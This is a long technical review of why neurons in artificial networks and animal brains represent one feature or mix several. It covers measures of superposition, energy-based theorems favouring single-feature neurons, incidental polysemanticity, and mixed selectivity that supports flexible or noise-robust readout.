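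Marshall and Kirchner found that α in an image autoencoder was slightly above 1 in the first layers, below 1 in the middle and 1 or more at the end. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI language model, it was below 1 throughout. They compared these slowly decaying spectra with that of the zebrafish brain, for which they cited an exponent of about 0.7. Training the autoencoder with more dropout generally made its spectra steeper, as their argument predicts. At a dropout rate of 20 per cent, α was already very close to 1.

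The comparison with animals is less secure. The published zebrafish study by Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025), *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, gives an exponent of 0.47 rather than 0.7. It used single-trial activity from the whole brain while the fish hunted or behaved spontaneously, whereas the mouse study averaged responses to repeated images. Wang and colleagues say that the two spectra need different interpretations. The mouse spectrum may not follow a single power law. Pospisil and Pillow reanalysed the mouse data in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* and found an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten components and 1.2 for the rest, according to *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* (Tatsukawa and Teramae, 2025). Marshall and Kirchner fitted their exponents only to components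 10 to 50, and the later layers of their autoencoder depart noticeably from a power law.

Tatsukawa and Teramae also question whether a flatter spectrum makes a code less informative. In their model, an ideal decoder can estimate the stimulus no less accurately when α drops below the critical value, because it can rely on the components that vary smoothly with the stimulus. But a flatter spectrum requires more activity, and when they added a penalty for energy use, the critical value of α became the best one.

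### Why a rotation defeats the prediction

None of these quantities depends on which features each neuron represents. Rotating the neural activity preserves the information, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and Tatsukawa and Teramae's energy cost, which is the sum of squared activities. The spectrum of the mouse cortex could therefore come from neurons that each represent one component or from neurons that each mix all of them.

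We can infer something about neurons from the number of features only in superposition, when there are more features than neurons. At least some neurons must then respond to more than one feature, but the number of features doesn't determine how many neurons are polysemantic or which features they combine. When there are enough neurons for every feature, a small R means only that a narrower layer could have carried the same information.

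### Superposition as lossy compression

An eigenspectrum can't count features in superposition either, because a layer of N neurons has at most N nonzero eigenvalues. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead use the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on the layer. They add up each latent's activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives a share pᵢ. The number of effective features is then

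F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

and the degree of superposition is F/N. If four latents have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70 per cent of the total and the others 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons that the layer would need to avoid interference. This interpretation is too strong when the shares are unequal, since those last four features would still need four perpendicular directions. F also doesn't measure how many bits the layer carries. For 1,000 equally common and equally strong features, F is 1,000 whether ten or 500 are active at once. The entropy in the formula is about 10 bits in both cases, which is enough to identify one feature, while identifying a set of ten takes 78 bits. Bereska and colleagues themselves recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way, not as a literal count.

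They tested the measure on 100 toy networks, each of which compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The values from autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' weights. In another test, F levelled off as the autoencoder grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the autoencoder split features into ever finer parts.

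Networks trained to sort or reverse short sequences didn't exceed a ratio of 1. When Bereska and colleagues narrowed the layer beyond that point, F fell with the width and performance eventually collapsed. They attribute this to features that are active too often, which fits Marshall and Kirchner's formula, since R is 1 when S is 0. Training can also change the number of features. In a network learning addition modulo 53, F dropped sharply just as the network began to generalise to new examples, though this was a single training run.

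Marshall and Kirchner argue that dropout makes neurons polysemantic, while Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced the number of effective features by up to 50 per cent, with the sharpest falls in narrow networks. The two are compatible, because if each feature is spread redundantly over more neurons, the layer has room for fewer features. Bereska and colleagues offer this explanation, but they didn't measure how many features each neuron responded to. They couldn't have inferred this from F, since rotating the activations and the autoencoder's directions together leaves every latent, and so F, unchanged. Neither paper therefore shows directly that dropout makes individual neurons more polysemantic.

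### Adversarial training can add features

Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to them because an attacker can exploit the interference between features. If so, adversarial training, which includes such examples in the training data, should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis found support for this in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), they report that changing either superposition or robustness changes the other.

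In image classifiers, Bereska and colleagues found that whether adversarial training raised or lowered F depended on how much capacity the network had for its task. Training raised F to as much as twice its original value with two classes, but with ten classes F often fell, by up to 60 per cent. Networks with only eight hidden neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a deeper network, ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half their features while late layers gained up to four times their original number.

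Marshall and Kirchner's argument fits the small networks better than the large ones. A network that is short of capacity has to give up some features to protect against disturbances. A network with spare capacity can add features instead, although F doesn't distinguish new properties of the image from extra versions of old ones. Bereska and colleagues can't explain some exceptions to this pattern. In some networks with three classes, for example, mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

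## When does saving energy give each neuron a single feature?

Saving energy favours one feature per neuron if neurons cannot output negative numbers, the layer has more neurons than features, and the features' extreme values can occur together. Theorists have worked out the exact conditions for simple linear networks. The features don't have to be statistically independent.

### Why an activity cost is not enough

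As the earlier two-neuron example showed, rotating a code doesn't change its total squared activity. For any rotation R,

‖Rz‖² = ‖z‖².

The next layer can undo the rotation by using the weights WR⁻¹ instead of W, and both have the same sum of squares. A squared penalty on activity, weights or both therefore can't favour monosemantic neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) points out that a network with mixed neurons can still keep whole functions in separate sets of dimensions.

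*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) explains that requiring outputs to be nonnegative breaks the rotational symmetry. Rotating a code usually makes some outputs negative. A neuron can avoid this by adding a constant offset to its output, but the offset uses energy.

### The price of an offset

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose there are k independent features e₁, …, e_k, each with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. A layer encodes them as

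z = Me + b,

where M holds the weights, b the offsets, and no output may be negative. The neurons' variances must add up to a fixed total C, since otherwise the layer could save energy by falling silent. Theorem 1 states that the codes with the lowest average ‖z‖² have at most one feature per neuron.

In their example, a neuron has weights of 0.8 and −0.6 on two features. Because the features are independent, the first can be at its lowest when the second is at its highest. The weighted sum then falls to −1.4a, so the neuron needs an offset of 1.4a, which adds 1.96a² to its mean squared activity. Two separate neurons with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 need offsets of 0.8a and 0.6a, which together add 1.00a². The total variance is the same in both cases. If the features are spread evenly over their range, the total mean squared activity is 2.29a² for the mixed neuron and 1.33a² for the two separate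 ones.

Two mixed neurons with outputs based on 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ use 72 per cent more energy than two neurons based on e₁ and e₂. This is the same ratio as before, so the saving doesn't come from having a second neuron.

The proof generalises the example. A neuron's mean squared activity is its variance plus the square of its mean. Its mean equals its offset, which must be at least a times the sum of the sizes of its weights. Squaring that sum produces a cross term for every pair of features, so the lowest possible energy for given weights is

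(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σ_{k≠l} |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|.

The first part is the same for every code. The second is zero only if no neuron has nonzero weights on two features.

Theorem 1 has a gap, because a fixed total variance doesn't force the layer to keep every feature. A layer in which one neuron represents one feature and all other neurons are silent also reaches the minimum.

### A corrected theorem

Theorem 2 closes the gap by requiring the layer to preserve its input. The layer now receives only mixtures of the features, x = De, and a linear readout must recover them exactly: x = Wz + bₓ. The theorem has four further assumptions:

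- the columns of D are perpendicular and equally long
- the squared readout weights add up to a fixed total
- the layer's activity is a linear function of the features plus an offset
- no output is negative.

Under these assumptions, every lowest-energy code has at most one feature per neuron and at least one neuron per feature. The layer separates the features even though it never receives them individually.

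The originally published version was wrong. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in its proof, and Whittington and colleagues have issued a correction. The original required only that the readout weights be finite, so there was no minimum, because the layer can keep halving its activity while the readout doubles its weights. The original also didn't assume that activity is linear in the features, and the conclusion is false without this assumption.

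The correction includes a counterexample with two independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. Let

u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2,

and let four neurons output ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). Every neuron depends on both features, yet a linear readout recovers them exactly, since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u. The code's energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same total readout weight, and no nonnegative code does better. Each neuron handles only one sign of its signal, so none needs an offset.

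Pairing neurons in this way also restores the symmetry. Because ReLU(u)² + ReLU(−u)² = u², the total energy is again the same for every rotation. Four neurons that split e₁ and e₂ in the same way are monosemantic and also have a total energy of exactly 2/3, so saving energy gives no reason to prefer either code in this example. The corrected theorem covers only linear codes, and Whittington and colleagues rely on experiments for nonlinear ones.

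### Range matters, not independence

Real features are often correlated. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact condition for each neuron to encode a single feature in any dataset, whether or not the features are independent. Theиr layer has more neurons than features, encodes the features linearly and must allow them to be recovered exactly. It minimises squared activity plus a multiple of the squared weights.

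Take features s₁ and s₂ with their averages subtracted, and if necessary reverse their signs so that neither extends further below zero than above it. A mixed neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ uses more energy than two separate neurons if

b² + 2w₁w₂ cov(s₁, s₂) > b₁² + b₂².

Here b is the offset the mixed neuron needs, b₁ and b₂ are the offsets of the separate neurons, and cov is the covariance. If mixing uses more energy for every pair of nonzero weights, the best code keeps the features separate. If it uses less for even one pair, the best code has some mixed neurons. The size of the penalty on weights doesn't matter, because separate codes already minimise that penalty for a given strength of encoding.

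The offset b depends on whether the two features reach their extremes together. Suppose two uncorrelated features each range from −a to a, and a mixed neuron has a weight of 0.71 on each:

| Combinations of values that occur | Lowest value of the mixed sum | Squared offset, mixed neuron | Squared offsets, two separate neurons | Cheaper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all of them (a square) | −1.41a | 2a² | a² | separate |
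| those within a circle | −a | a² | a² | neither |
| those within a diamond | −0.71a | 0.5a² | a² | mixed |

For the circle, single-feature and mixed neurons use the same energy because the circle looks the same after any rotation. The diamond is a square turned by 45 degrees, so the neurons that use the least energy align with its sides rather than with the features. If every combination of extreme values occurs, giving each neuron a single feature uses the least energy, however strongly the features are correlated.

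Dorrell and colleagues extended this last result to costs that grow as activity raised to any power greater than one. If the cost is proportional to activity, their proof guarantees only that single-feature neurons are no worse than mixed ones.

They also turned the condition into a geometric test. Plot every data point and stretch a rubber band around them all. Then form the matrix

F = [ m₁² −c ; −c m₂² ],

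where m₁ and m₂ are the lowest values of the two features, c is their covariance, and the semicolon separates the rows. The points y that satisfy yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 usually form an ellipse. The best code separates the features if the ellipse lies inside the rubber band, and mixes them if any part sticks out. For the three shapes in the table, the ellipse is a circle of radius a, which fits inside the square, coincides with the circle and sticks out of the diamond.

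A single data point can therefore determine whether the network keeps features separate. Dorrell and colleagues built two datasets identical except for one point near a corner. With the point, the band enclosed the ellipse and the optimised network kept the features separate. Without it, some neurons mixed features. Across many other datasets, the condition correctly predicted which codes would be separate, whereas a measure of statistical dependence between the features did not.

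They then tried a task that their theorem doesn't strictly cover. A network with 25 ReLU neurons received a 9 × 9 image with one bright pixel. It had to output two numbers from one to nine, one for the region the pixel was in ("where") and one for its position within that region ("what"). With penalties on activity and weights, and with all combinations of the two numbers equally common, the network used separate groups of neurons for each number. Without the penalties and the nonnegativity constraint, its neurons responded to both.

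Dorrell and colleagues next removed some combinations of the two numbers from the training data. Removing those around one corner of the range made the neurons increasingly mixed, while removing those along the diagonals had little effect. Duplicating some combinations to correlate the numbers caused less mixing than removing a corner did when both changes made the numbers equally dependent.

Removing one corner point was not enough to cause mixing here, which agrees with the geometric test. With their average subtracted, the numbers run from −4 to 4, so the ellipse is almost a circle of radius 4. Removing the corner leaves a new edge about 5 units from the centre, which is still outside the circle.

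### Features that are present or absent

The features that interpretability researchers look for are mostly absent. Suppose two features each have the value 1 with probability p, which is at most one half, and are otherwise 0. They are present together with probability q, and sometimes both are absent. A neuron with positive weights a and b outputs af₁ + bf₂. It needs no offset, and its mean squared activity is

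(a² + b²)p + 2abq.

The last term comes from inputs where both features are present, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab. Two separate neurons with the same weights use only (a² + b²)p. Mixed neurons with one or two negative weights also use more than separate ones. By Dorrell and colleagues' condition, separate neurons are therefore best if the features sometimes occur together, even rarely, but not always.

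Giving each neuron a single feature saves little energy when the features are rare. If the weights are equal and the features are independent, so that q = p², mixing increases energy use by a fraction p, which is 10 per cent for features present a tenth of the time and 1 per cent for those present a hundredth of the time.

Rare co-occurrence leads to the opposite conclusion in the superposition account. When two features had only one dimension, it made sharing that dimension better than losing a feature. In the energy theorems, neurons outnumber features, so the second feature can use another neuron, and the theorems include no penalty for having that neuron. Sharing wouldn't reduce the number of neurons needed anyway, because the theorems assume exact linear recovery, which takes at least k neurons for k features under any code. The theorems therefore don't predict that a layer with fewer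 neurons than features will avoid superposition.

Because the network must recover every input exactly, even a combination of features that occurs once in a billion inputs can determine which code is best. In one of Dorrell and colleagues' examples, the data consisted of the four corners of a square, one of which occurred only 1 per cent of the time. This is equivalent to two features that are each present 34 per cent of the time and together 1 per cent of the time. The network represented all four corners and separated the features when errors were penalised heavily, but with a smaller penalty it left out the rare corner and mixed the features.

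The formula for present-or-absent features suggests why. A neuron that outputs 1 − f₁ − f₂ responds when neither feature is present, and its output would be negative only if both were present. If the network ignores that case, the neuron needs no additional offset, and with features this common, adding some of its activity to the code saves energy overall. A network that tolerates some error can therefore mix features that rarely occur together, even when it has plenty of neurons.

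### Tests in deeper networks

Whittington and colleagues trained a linear network with one hidden layer of 188 neurons on data generated from six independent features. With a nonnegativity constraint and penalties on both activity and weights, each feature got its own group of neurons. When any one of these three conditions was removed, neurons mixed several features.

Networks with five hidden layers of ReLU neurons also separated the features, in every layer. When the researchers cubed the input values, the early layers mixed the features and only the later ones separated them. The early layers had to undo the cubing, so they couldn't represent the features linearly. The final hidden layer feeds a linear readout, as in the theorem.

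Autoencoders gave similar results. Those with ten latents recovered six features from 50-dimensional data, whether the features were mixed linearly or nonlinearly. Whittington and colleagues also trained variational autoencoders, which compress data into noisy latents, on computer-generated images with six underlying features. The standard training loss for these networks already penalises latent activity. When they also required nonnegative latents and penalised the weights, the networks separated the features about as well as methods designed to do so, and often better.

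Dorrell and colleagues also tested whether range matters on 12,288 more realistic images, using an autoencoder with twelve latents for six features. Again, removing corners of the features' range reduced separation more than correlating the features or removing central values did. This autoencoder restricted each latent to ten possible values instead of making it nonnegative, so the experiment is more direct evidence for the effect of range than for the effect of energy.

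All these networks had more neurons or latents than features, and the researchers chose the penalties. The results show that the theory's main predictions hold in nonlinear and deep networks, but they don't show what happens when there are fewer neurons than features. Whether language models meet the theorems' conditions depends on how their developers train them.

### When a sparsity penalty does not separate features

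Whittington and colleagues concluded that ReLUs help separate features because they make activity nonnegative, not because they make it sparse by silencing many neurons. They tested the effect of sparsity with the same six features and one hidden layer. A penalty that encourages sparse activity left the neurons mixed at every strength they tried, and a sparsity penalty on the weights didn't separate the features either.

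Every feature in this test was always present, with values spread evenly over a range, whereas a feature like "this text is in French" is usually absent. This difference affects whether a penalty on absolute activity favours mixing or separation. With two such features between −1 and 1, and neurons that can output negative numbers, the absolute activities of two aligned neurons add up to 1 on average, compared with 0.94 for neurons rotated by 45 degrees, so the penalty favours mixing. When only one feature is present, the aligned neurons have the lower total, as noted earlier, so the penalty favours separation.

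In another experiment consistent with this, they trained an autoencoder on six examples, each representing a different category, so that exactly one category was present at a time. Here a penalty on absolute activity separated the categories. Nonnegativity with the energy penalties did too, as another of their theorems predicts for categories. The finding that sparsity doesn't separate features therefore applies to dense features and shouldn't be extended to rare ones.

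### Space and reward in the entorhinal cortex

The theory has also helped explain cells in the entorhinal cortex, a brain area involved in navigation. Grid cells there fire when an animal is at any of the positions in a hexagonal lattice. Object-vector cells fire when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object.

Whittington and colleagues trained a model to predict its location, nearby objects and the best action in a small simulated world. When objects could appear anywhere, a nonnegative model developed two populations of neurons, one resembling grid cells and the other resembling object-vector cells. Without nonnegativity, the model developed only one population, with irregular firing patterns. When the objects stayed in the same places, the grid-like patterns bent towards the objects.

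Two rodent experiments published in 2019 differed in a similar way. Boccara and colleagues reported that grid cells shifted their firing towards rewarded places, so they responded to both space and reward. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the grid pattern, but the cells still represented only space. Reward and position were not independent in either experiment, so a theory based on independence can't explain why the results differed.

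Dorrell and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of position and reward combinations the animals could encounter. Boccara's team kept the possible reward locations fixed during each day, which ruled out many combinations. Butler's team alternated between fixed rewards and periods when the animals searched for randomly placed ones, so every combination could occur. Dorrell and colleagues then trained recurrent networks, which carry activity from one time step to the next, on mixtures of rooms with fixed and random rewards. The networks kept separate neurons for position and reward unless every room had fixed rewards.

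This explains a puzzling disagreement well, but the recordings came before the theory. A stronger test would be to predict the result of a new experiment that varies the possible combinations.

Range also helps explain why grid cells come in groups, called modules, each with its own lattice spacing. Dorrell and colleagues studied networks that had to produce two waves. If one wave's frequency was an integer multiple of the other's, the neurons mixed the two waves. For example, cos 2t is at its highest whenever cos t is at its lowest, so the two never reach their lowest values together and one corner of their joint range is missing. If the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, every combination of values came arbitrarily close to occurring, and each wave had its own neurons. Other non-integer ratios also led to separation in simulations, though the proof covers only some cases. The frequencies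 in the optimal grid codes that Dorrell and colleagues consider are not integer multiples of one another, which fits the separate modules in the brain.

Some neurons that look mixed may respond only to a feature that the experimenter didn't measure. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each neuron followed one object, but neurons for the third object looked mixed when the analysis included only the other two. Correlations can also mislead in recordings of real neurons. *INTENSE* (2026) reports that most neurons that looked mixed carried information about only one variable after controlling for correlations in the animals' behaviour. Some neurons do combine variables, such as entorhinal cells that respond to both position and velocity, but saving energy is only one possible reason why.

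### Overlapping inputs, unique neurons and ON-OFF pairs

The range condition assumes that the input represents different features in perpendicular directions. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues derived an exact condition without this assumption. If two features overlap in the input, a penalty on weights favours overlap in the next layer too. Neurons can then mix features that they would separate based on range alone. The effects of overlap and range can also oppose each other, so that the best code separates features it would otherwise mix. The geometric test still applies, but the ellipse now depends on the overlap and the strength of the weight penalty.

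They also considered networks that may make errors. In one example, a lightly penalised network separated the features, but a more heavily penalised one trained on the same data mixed them. Increasing the pressure to save energy therefore doesn't always make neurons more selective.

Even this more general theorem doesn't cover an input that is already in superposition, because it requires the features' directions in the input to be linearly independent. That is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

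*Convex Efficient Coding* also examines when an optimal code determines its individual neurons. For many efficient-coding problems, there is only one optimal pattern of similarities between the layer's responses to different inputs. Rotating the neurons leaves these similarities unchanged, so they don't generally determine what each neuron does. Requiring nonnegative responses can remove this ambiguity. If two neurons sometimes produce the responses (1, 0) and (0, 1), any rotation that doesn't just swap the neurons makes a response negative. If their responses always point in more similar directions, such as (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), a small rotation keeps all responses positive and gives an equally good code with different neurons.

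The paper proves a general version of this. If the neurons' responses are spread out enough, every optimal network contains the same neurons, perhaps in a different order. This supports studying neurons one at a time, but a uniquely determined neuron may still respond to a mix of features. The general method needs more neurons than data points, although a solution that uses only a few neurons remains optimal in a narrower layer.

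Finally, the paper considers when a single variable should have a pair of ON and OFF neurons, a nonlinear code that the earlier theorems excluded. For a variable I that is never negative, the best code uses only ON neurons if

probability(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩²/⟨I²⟩,

where the angle brackets denote averages. Suppose a feature is present with probability p and then takes any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Its average is p/2 and its average square is p/3, so the right-hand side is 3p/4. The feature needs only ON neurons if 1 − p is greater than 3p/4, which means that p is below 4/7. More common features get OFF neurons as well. Dorrell and colleagues use the result to explain why the retina, whose code is dense, splits signals into ON and OFF channels, while sparser codes in the cortex often don't.

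The threshold also probably limits where the counterexample to the original Theorem 2 applies. That example used ON-OFF pairs for two dense features centred on zero, and the pairs removed any energy advantage for monosemantic neurons. An OFF neuron is of little use for a feature that is absent most of the time, so the energy argument for monosemantic neurons may be stronger for rare features. However, the threshold has been proved only for one variable at a time.

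## Why do neurons mix features even when there are enough neurons?

Even when there are enough neurons, they can mix features because of how training happened to start, because mixing makes later computations easier, or because it protects a message against noise. Saving energy can also favour mixing when some combinations of feature values never occur, as the last section explained. These causes are easy to overlook, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that equating polysemanticity with superposition has led to confused research proposals.

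### An accident at the start of training

Training starts from random weights, so one neuron responds slightly more to a given feature than the others do, and training strengthens that response. If the same neuron happens to respond most to two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both. Lecomte and colleagues describe this effect in *Incidental polysemanticity*.

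Their network resembles the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but has at least as many hidden neurons (m) as features (n). It has no biases, and its output is ReLU(WᵀWf). The training data contain one feature at a time, always with the value 1. The loss is

Σᵢ [(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |wᵢₖ|],

where wᵢₖ is the weight of feature i on neuron k. The first term is the error in reading the feature itself and the second is interference. The third is a penalty on absolute activity, because when only feature i is present, its weights are the neurons' outputs.

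The hidden neurons can output negative numbers, so two features can share a neuron by using opposite signs, as in the first section's example. Because the features never occur together, sharing has exactly the same loss as giving each feature its own neuron.

The penalty concentrates each feature on a single neuron. Leaving out interference and constant factors, each nonzero weight changes at the rate

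d|wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − |wᵢ|²)|wᵢₖ| − λ.

The upward push is proportional to the weight, while the downward push is the same for all weights, so weights above λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) grow and smaller ones shrink. With λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1 when |wᵢ|² is 0.9, and 0.5 when |wᵢ|² is 0.98. As the small weights disappear, |wᵢ| gets closer to 1 and the threshold rises, until only one weight is left. This takes training time on the order of 1/λ.

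Two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. Half the time the two weights have opposite signs and the neuron keeps both features. If the signs are the same, interference shrinks both weights, the smaller one faster, and at least one of the features has to move to another neuron. Since there are about n²/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

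(n²/2) × (1/m) × (1/2) = n²/(4m).

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range of widths, and the number of polysemantic neurons fit the formula well. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature.

The result depends on the special assumptions that a neuron can have negative outputs and that the features never occur together. A ReLU neuron has no negative outputs to assign to a second feature, although sharing could still be harmless if the next layer could use context to distinguish the features. A reader commenting on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if the features sometimes occurred together, because the neuron's positive and negative outputs would then cancel. According to the reply,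 this was worth testing, but most unrelated features occur together only very rarely.

Few networks are trained with a penalty on absolute activity, but *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later paper on the same effect, reports that noise in the neurons can also produce it. *Emergence of sparse representations from noise* finds that training with noise encourages sparse activity by itself, which helps explain why noise could replace the penalty. Either way, pressure towards sparse activity can align features with neurons without ensuring that each neuron represents only one feature.

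### There may be more ways to overlap

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found polysemantic neurons in a network with more neurons than it needed. The network had 16 inputs, each on or off, and 16 hidden ReLU neurons. Its task was to output "true" if both inputs in any of eight fixed pairs were on. Eight hidden neurons would have been enough, one for each pair.

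The trained network instead used six neurons to detect inputs 3 and 11 together, and four to detect inputs 9 and 13, with two neurons in common. One neuron responded to four pairs, while another hardly contributed. The network still worked because the codes for any two pairs shared only a few neurons. Inputs 3 and 4, which are not a pair, jointly activated two of the neurons that counted towards "true", while inputs 3 and 11 activated six. Neurons with negative output weights offset most false signals.

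Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because there are far more of them than monosemantic ones. In a monosemantic code, each of the 16 neurons serves one of the eight pairs or none, so there are at most 9¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, such codes. If each pair can instead use any four neurons, there are about 10²⁶ codes, all of which overlap because the eight pairs would need 32 neurons to avoid sharing. This count is only suggestive, since many of these codes would overlap too much to work. Adler and colleagues say their hypothesis still needs more evidence or a proof.

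Counting solutions also doesn't show how often training reaches each one. That depends on the starting weights, which make overlap likely here. If their signs are random, a neuron starts with positive weights on both inputs of a quarter of the pairs on average, or two of the eight. In related networks that had to detect groups of four inputs, the number of useful all-positive patterns rose rapidly during the first pass through the data and stopped rising after the second. Training seems to strengthen existing overlaps, much as in Lecomte and colleagues' model.

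Those related networks were also polysemantic without superposition. With 64 neurons and only four groups to detect, each group used about 14 of the roughly 32 neurons that counted towards "true", so the groups had to share neurons. Yet errors began to appear once there were about as many groups as neurons, so the networks never accurately computed many more features than they had neurons.

### Mixing that helps the next neuron

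Mixing can also be useful. Suppose a later neuron should respond when exactly one of two features is present. If it receives only f₁ and f₂, with weights a and b and a threshold t, it needs

a > t, b > t, a + b < t and 0 < t.

The first two conditions make a + b larger than 2t, which contradicts the third. Adding a neuron that outputs f₁ + f₂ doesn't help, because the later neuron could already compute that sum. But if the added neuron responds only when both features are present, f₁f₂, the later neuron can solve the task by computing f₁ + f₂ − 2f₁f₂. A neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity if its response to a combination differs from the sum of its responses to the parts.

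*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term "mixed selectivity" to work by Rigotti and colleagues on monkey prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory. They analysed 237 neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. The first object was one of four, the second was one of the remaining three, and the memory test was either recognition or recall, which made 24 conditions. Many neurons showed nonlinear mixed selectivity. For example, one responded to a particular object when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task.

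Rigotti and colleagues measured how useful this mixing was by counting how many ways of dividing the 24 conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn. If it can learn N groupings, the dimension of the activity is about log₂ N. As they added neurons to the analysis, including artificial ones resampled from the recordings, the dimension approached its maximum of 24, which corresponds to almost 17 million groupings. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable gave fewer than 8 dimensions.

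In the recall task, the dimension was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials but fell when the monkeys made errors, even though a decoder could still identify both objects just as well. This drop disappeared when the researchers subtracted the nonlinear part of the mixing, but remained when they subtracted the linear part. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice that had to combine two visual cues. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex carried 86 per cent less information about the correct combination on error trials. These are correlations, so something else, such as a lapse of attention, might cause both the change in activity and the mistake.

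Mixing alone doesn't show that a brain has organised its neurons for flexible readout, because random connections can also produce it. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a simulated reservoir network, which has fixed random connections and learns only in its readout. Of its 1,000 neurons, 99.9 per cent had mixed selectivity. The prefrontal cortex may also be short of neurons. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) note that a single demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled cells there. If every cell had only one function, a monkey could learn only two or three tasks before running out of neurons.

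Mixed selectivity isn't quite the same as polysemanticity. A neuron that responds only to red squares mixes colour and shape, but it is monosemantic if "red square" counts as a feature. A neuron that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars is polysemantic, because it responds to either one alone. Nonlinear mixing therefore explains why a network would represent combinations, but not necessarily why its neurons respond to unrelated things.

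### What flexible readout costs

A code that can support any grouping of conditions doesn't favour sensible ones, such as grouping by colour. Suppose a layer has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, and a readout learns to report colour from red squares, red triangles and blue squares. It learns nothing about blue triangles, because their neuron was never active during training. If the layer instead has separate neurons for colour and shape, a readout trained on the same examples also works on blue triangles. But no linear readout from that layer can pick out "red squares and blue triangles", which is the exactly-one problem again.

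The brain may use the two kinds of code one after the other. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Activity in the prefrontal cortex first represented the numbers and their order in detail. It then shifted to a low-dimensional code for "same" or "different" that also worked for new pairs of numbers.

Dorrell and colleagues showed, using networks for position and reward, that the combinations of values that occur in training partly determine whether a network mixes variables or keeps them in separate modules. A network can also mix variables in only some of its units. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes a recurrent network that learned to judge either colour or motion, depending on a cue. About 22 per cent of its units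 responded to both the task rule and the stimulus.

### More reliable for the same energy

The strongest efficiency argument for mixing concerns noise. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compares codes for K features that each have n possible values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of values of O features, and the layer has a neuron for every such combination. A code of order 1 has no mixing.

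Errors are most likely between the two stimuli with the most similar responses. If Δ is the distance between those responses and P is the energy, measured as the sum of squared activities, then

Δ²/P = 2O/K.

Both codes use four neurons to represent two colours and two shapes. A red square activates two neurons in the unmixed code, "red" and "square", while in the mixed code it activates only one, "red square". Changing the square to a triangle changes the output of two neurons in either code, so the mixed code separates the two inputs equally well with half the energy.

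With more features or values, mixed codes need more neurons. The table shows three features with five values each. The error rates come from Johnston and colleagues' approximation for independent Gaussian noise. All three codes use the same energy, and the square root of that energy is nine times the standard deviation of the noise.

| Order of the code | Neurons | Δ²/P | Approximate error rate |
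|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no mixing) | 15 | 0.67 | 1 in 700 |
| 2 | 75 | 1.33 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 3 (full mixing) | 125 | 2 | 1 in 80 million |

Idle neurons also use energy, as in Levy and Baxter's problem. When Johnston and colleagues included this energy, some mixed code was still better than the unmixed one whenever the total energy, in their model's units, was at least n²K² for K features with n values each. For three features, this threshold is 225 with five values each but 22,500 with fifty, so separate neurons can be better when energy is limited and features need fine gradations. They can also be better when the size of an error matters more than its frequency, because a fully mixed code is as likely to confuse very different stimuli as similar ones. Partial mixing reduces this problem and makes it easier to generalise.

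Bats seem to switch between mixing features and keeping them separate. Johnston and colleagues cite recordings in which bats' head-direction neurons tended to mix horizontal and vertical angle during fast manoeuvres, when there was little time to average out noise, and to keep them separate during long, steady flights. They also reanalysed 61 neurons from the parietal cortex of monkeys that had to categorise a moving pattern while sometimes making an unrelated eye movement. Of these, 31 responded to particular combinations of category and eye movement. These combinations were of no use in the task, which suggests that the neurons mixed features for reliability, although random connections could also produce the mixing.

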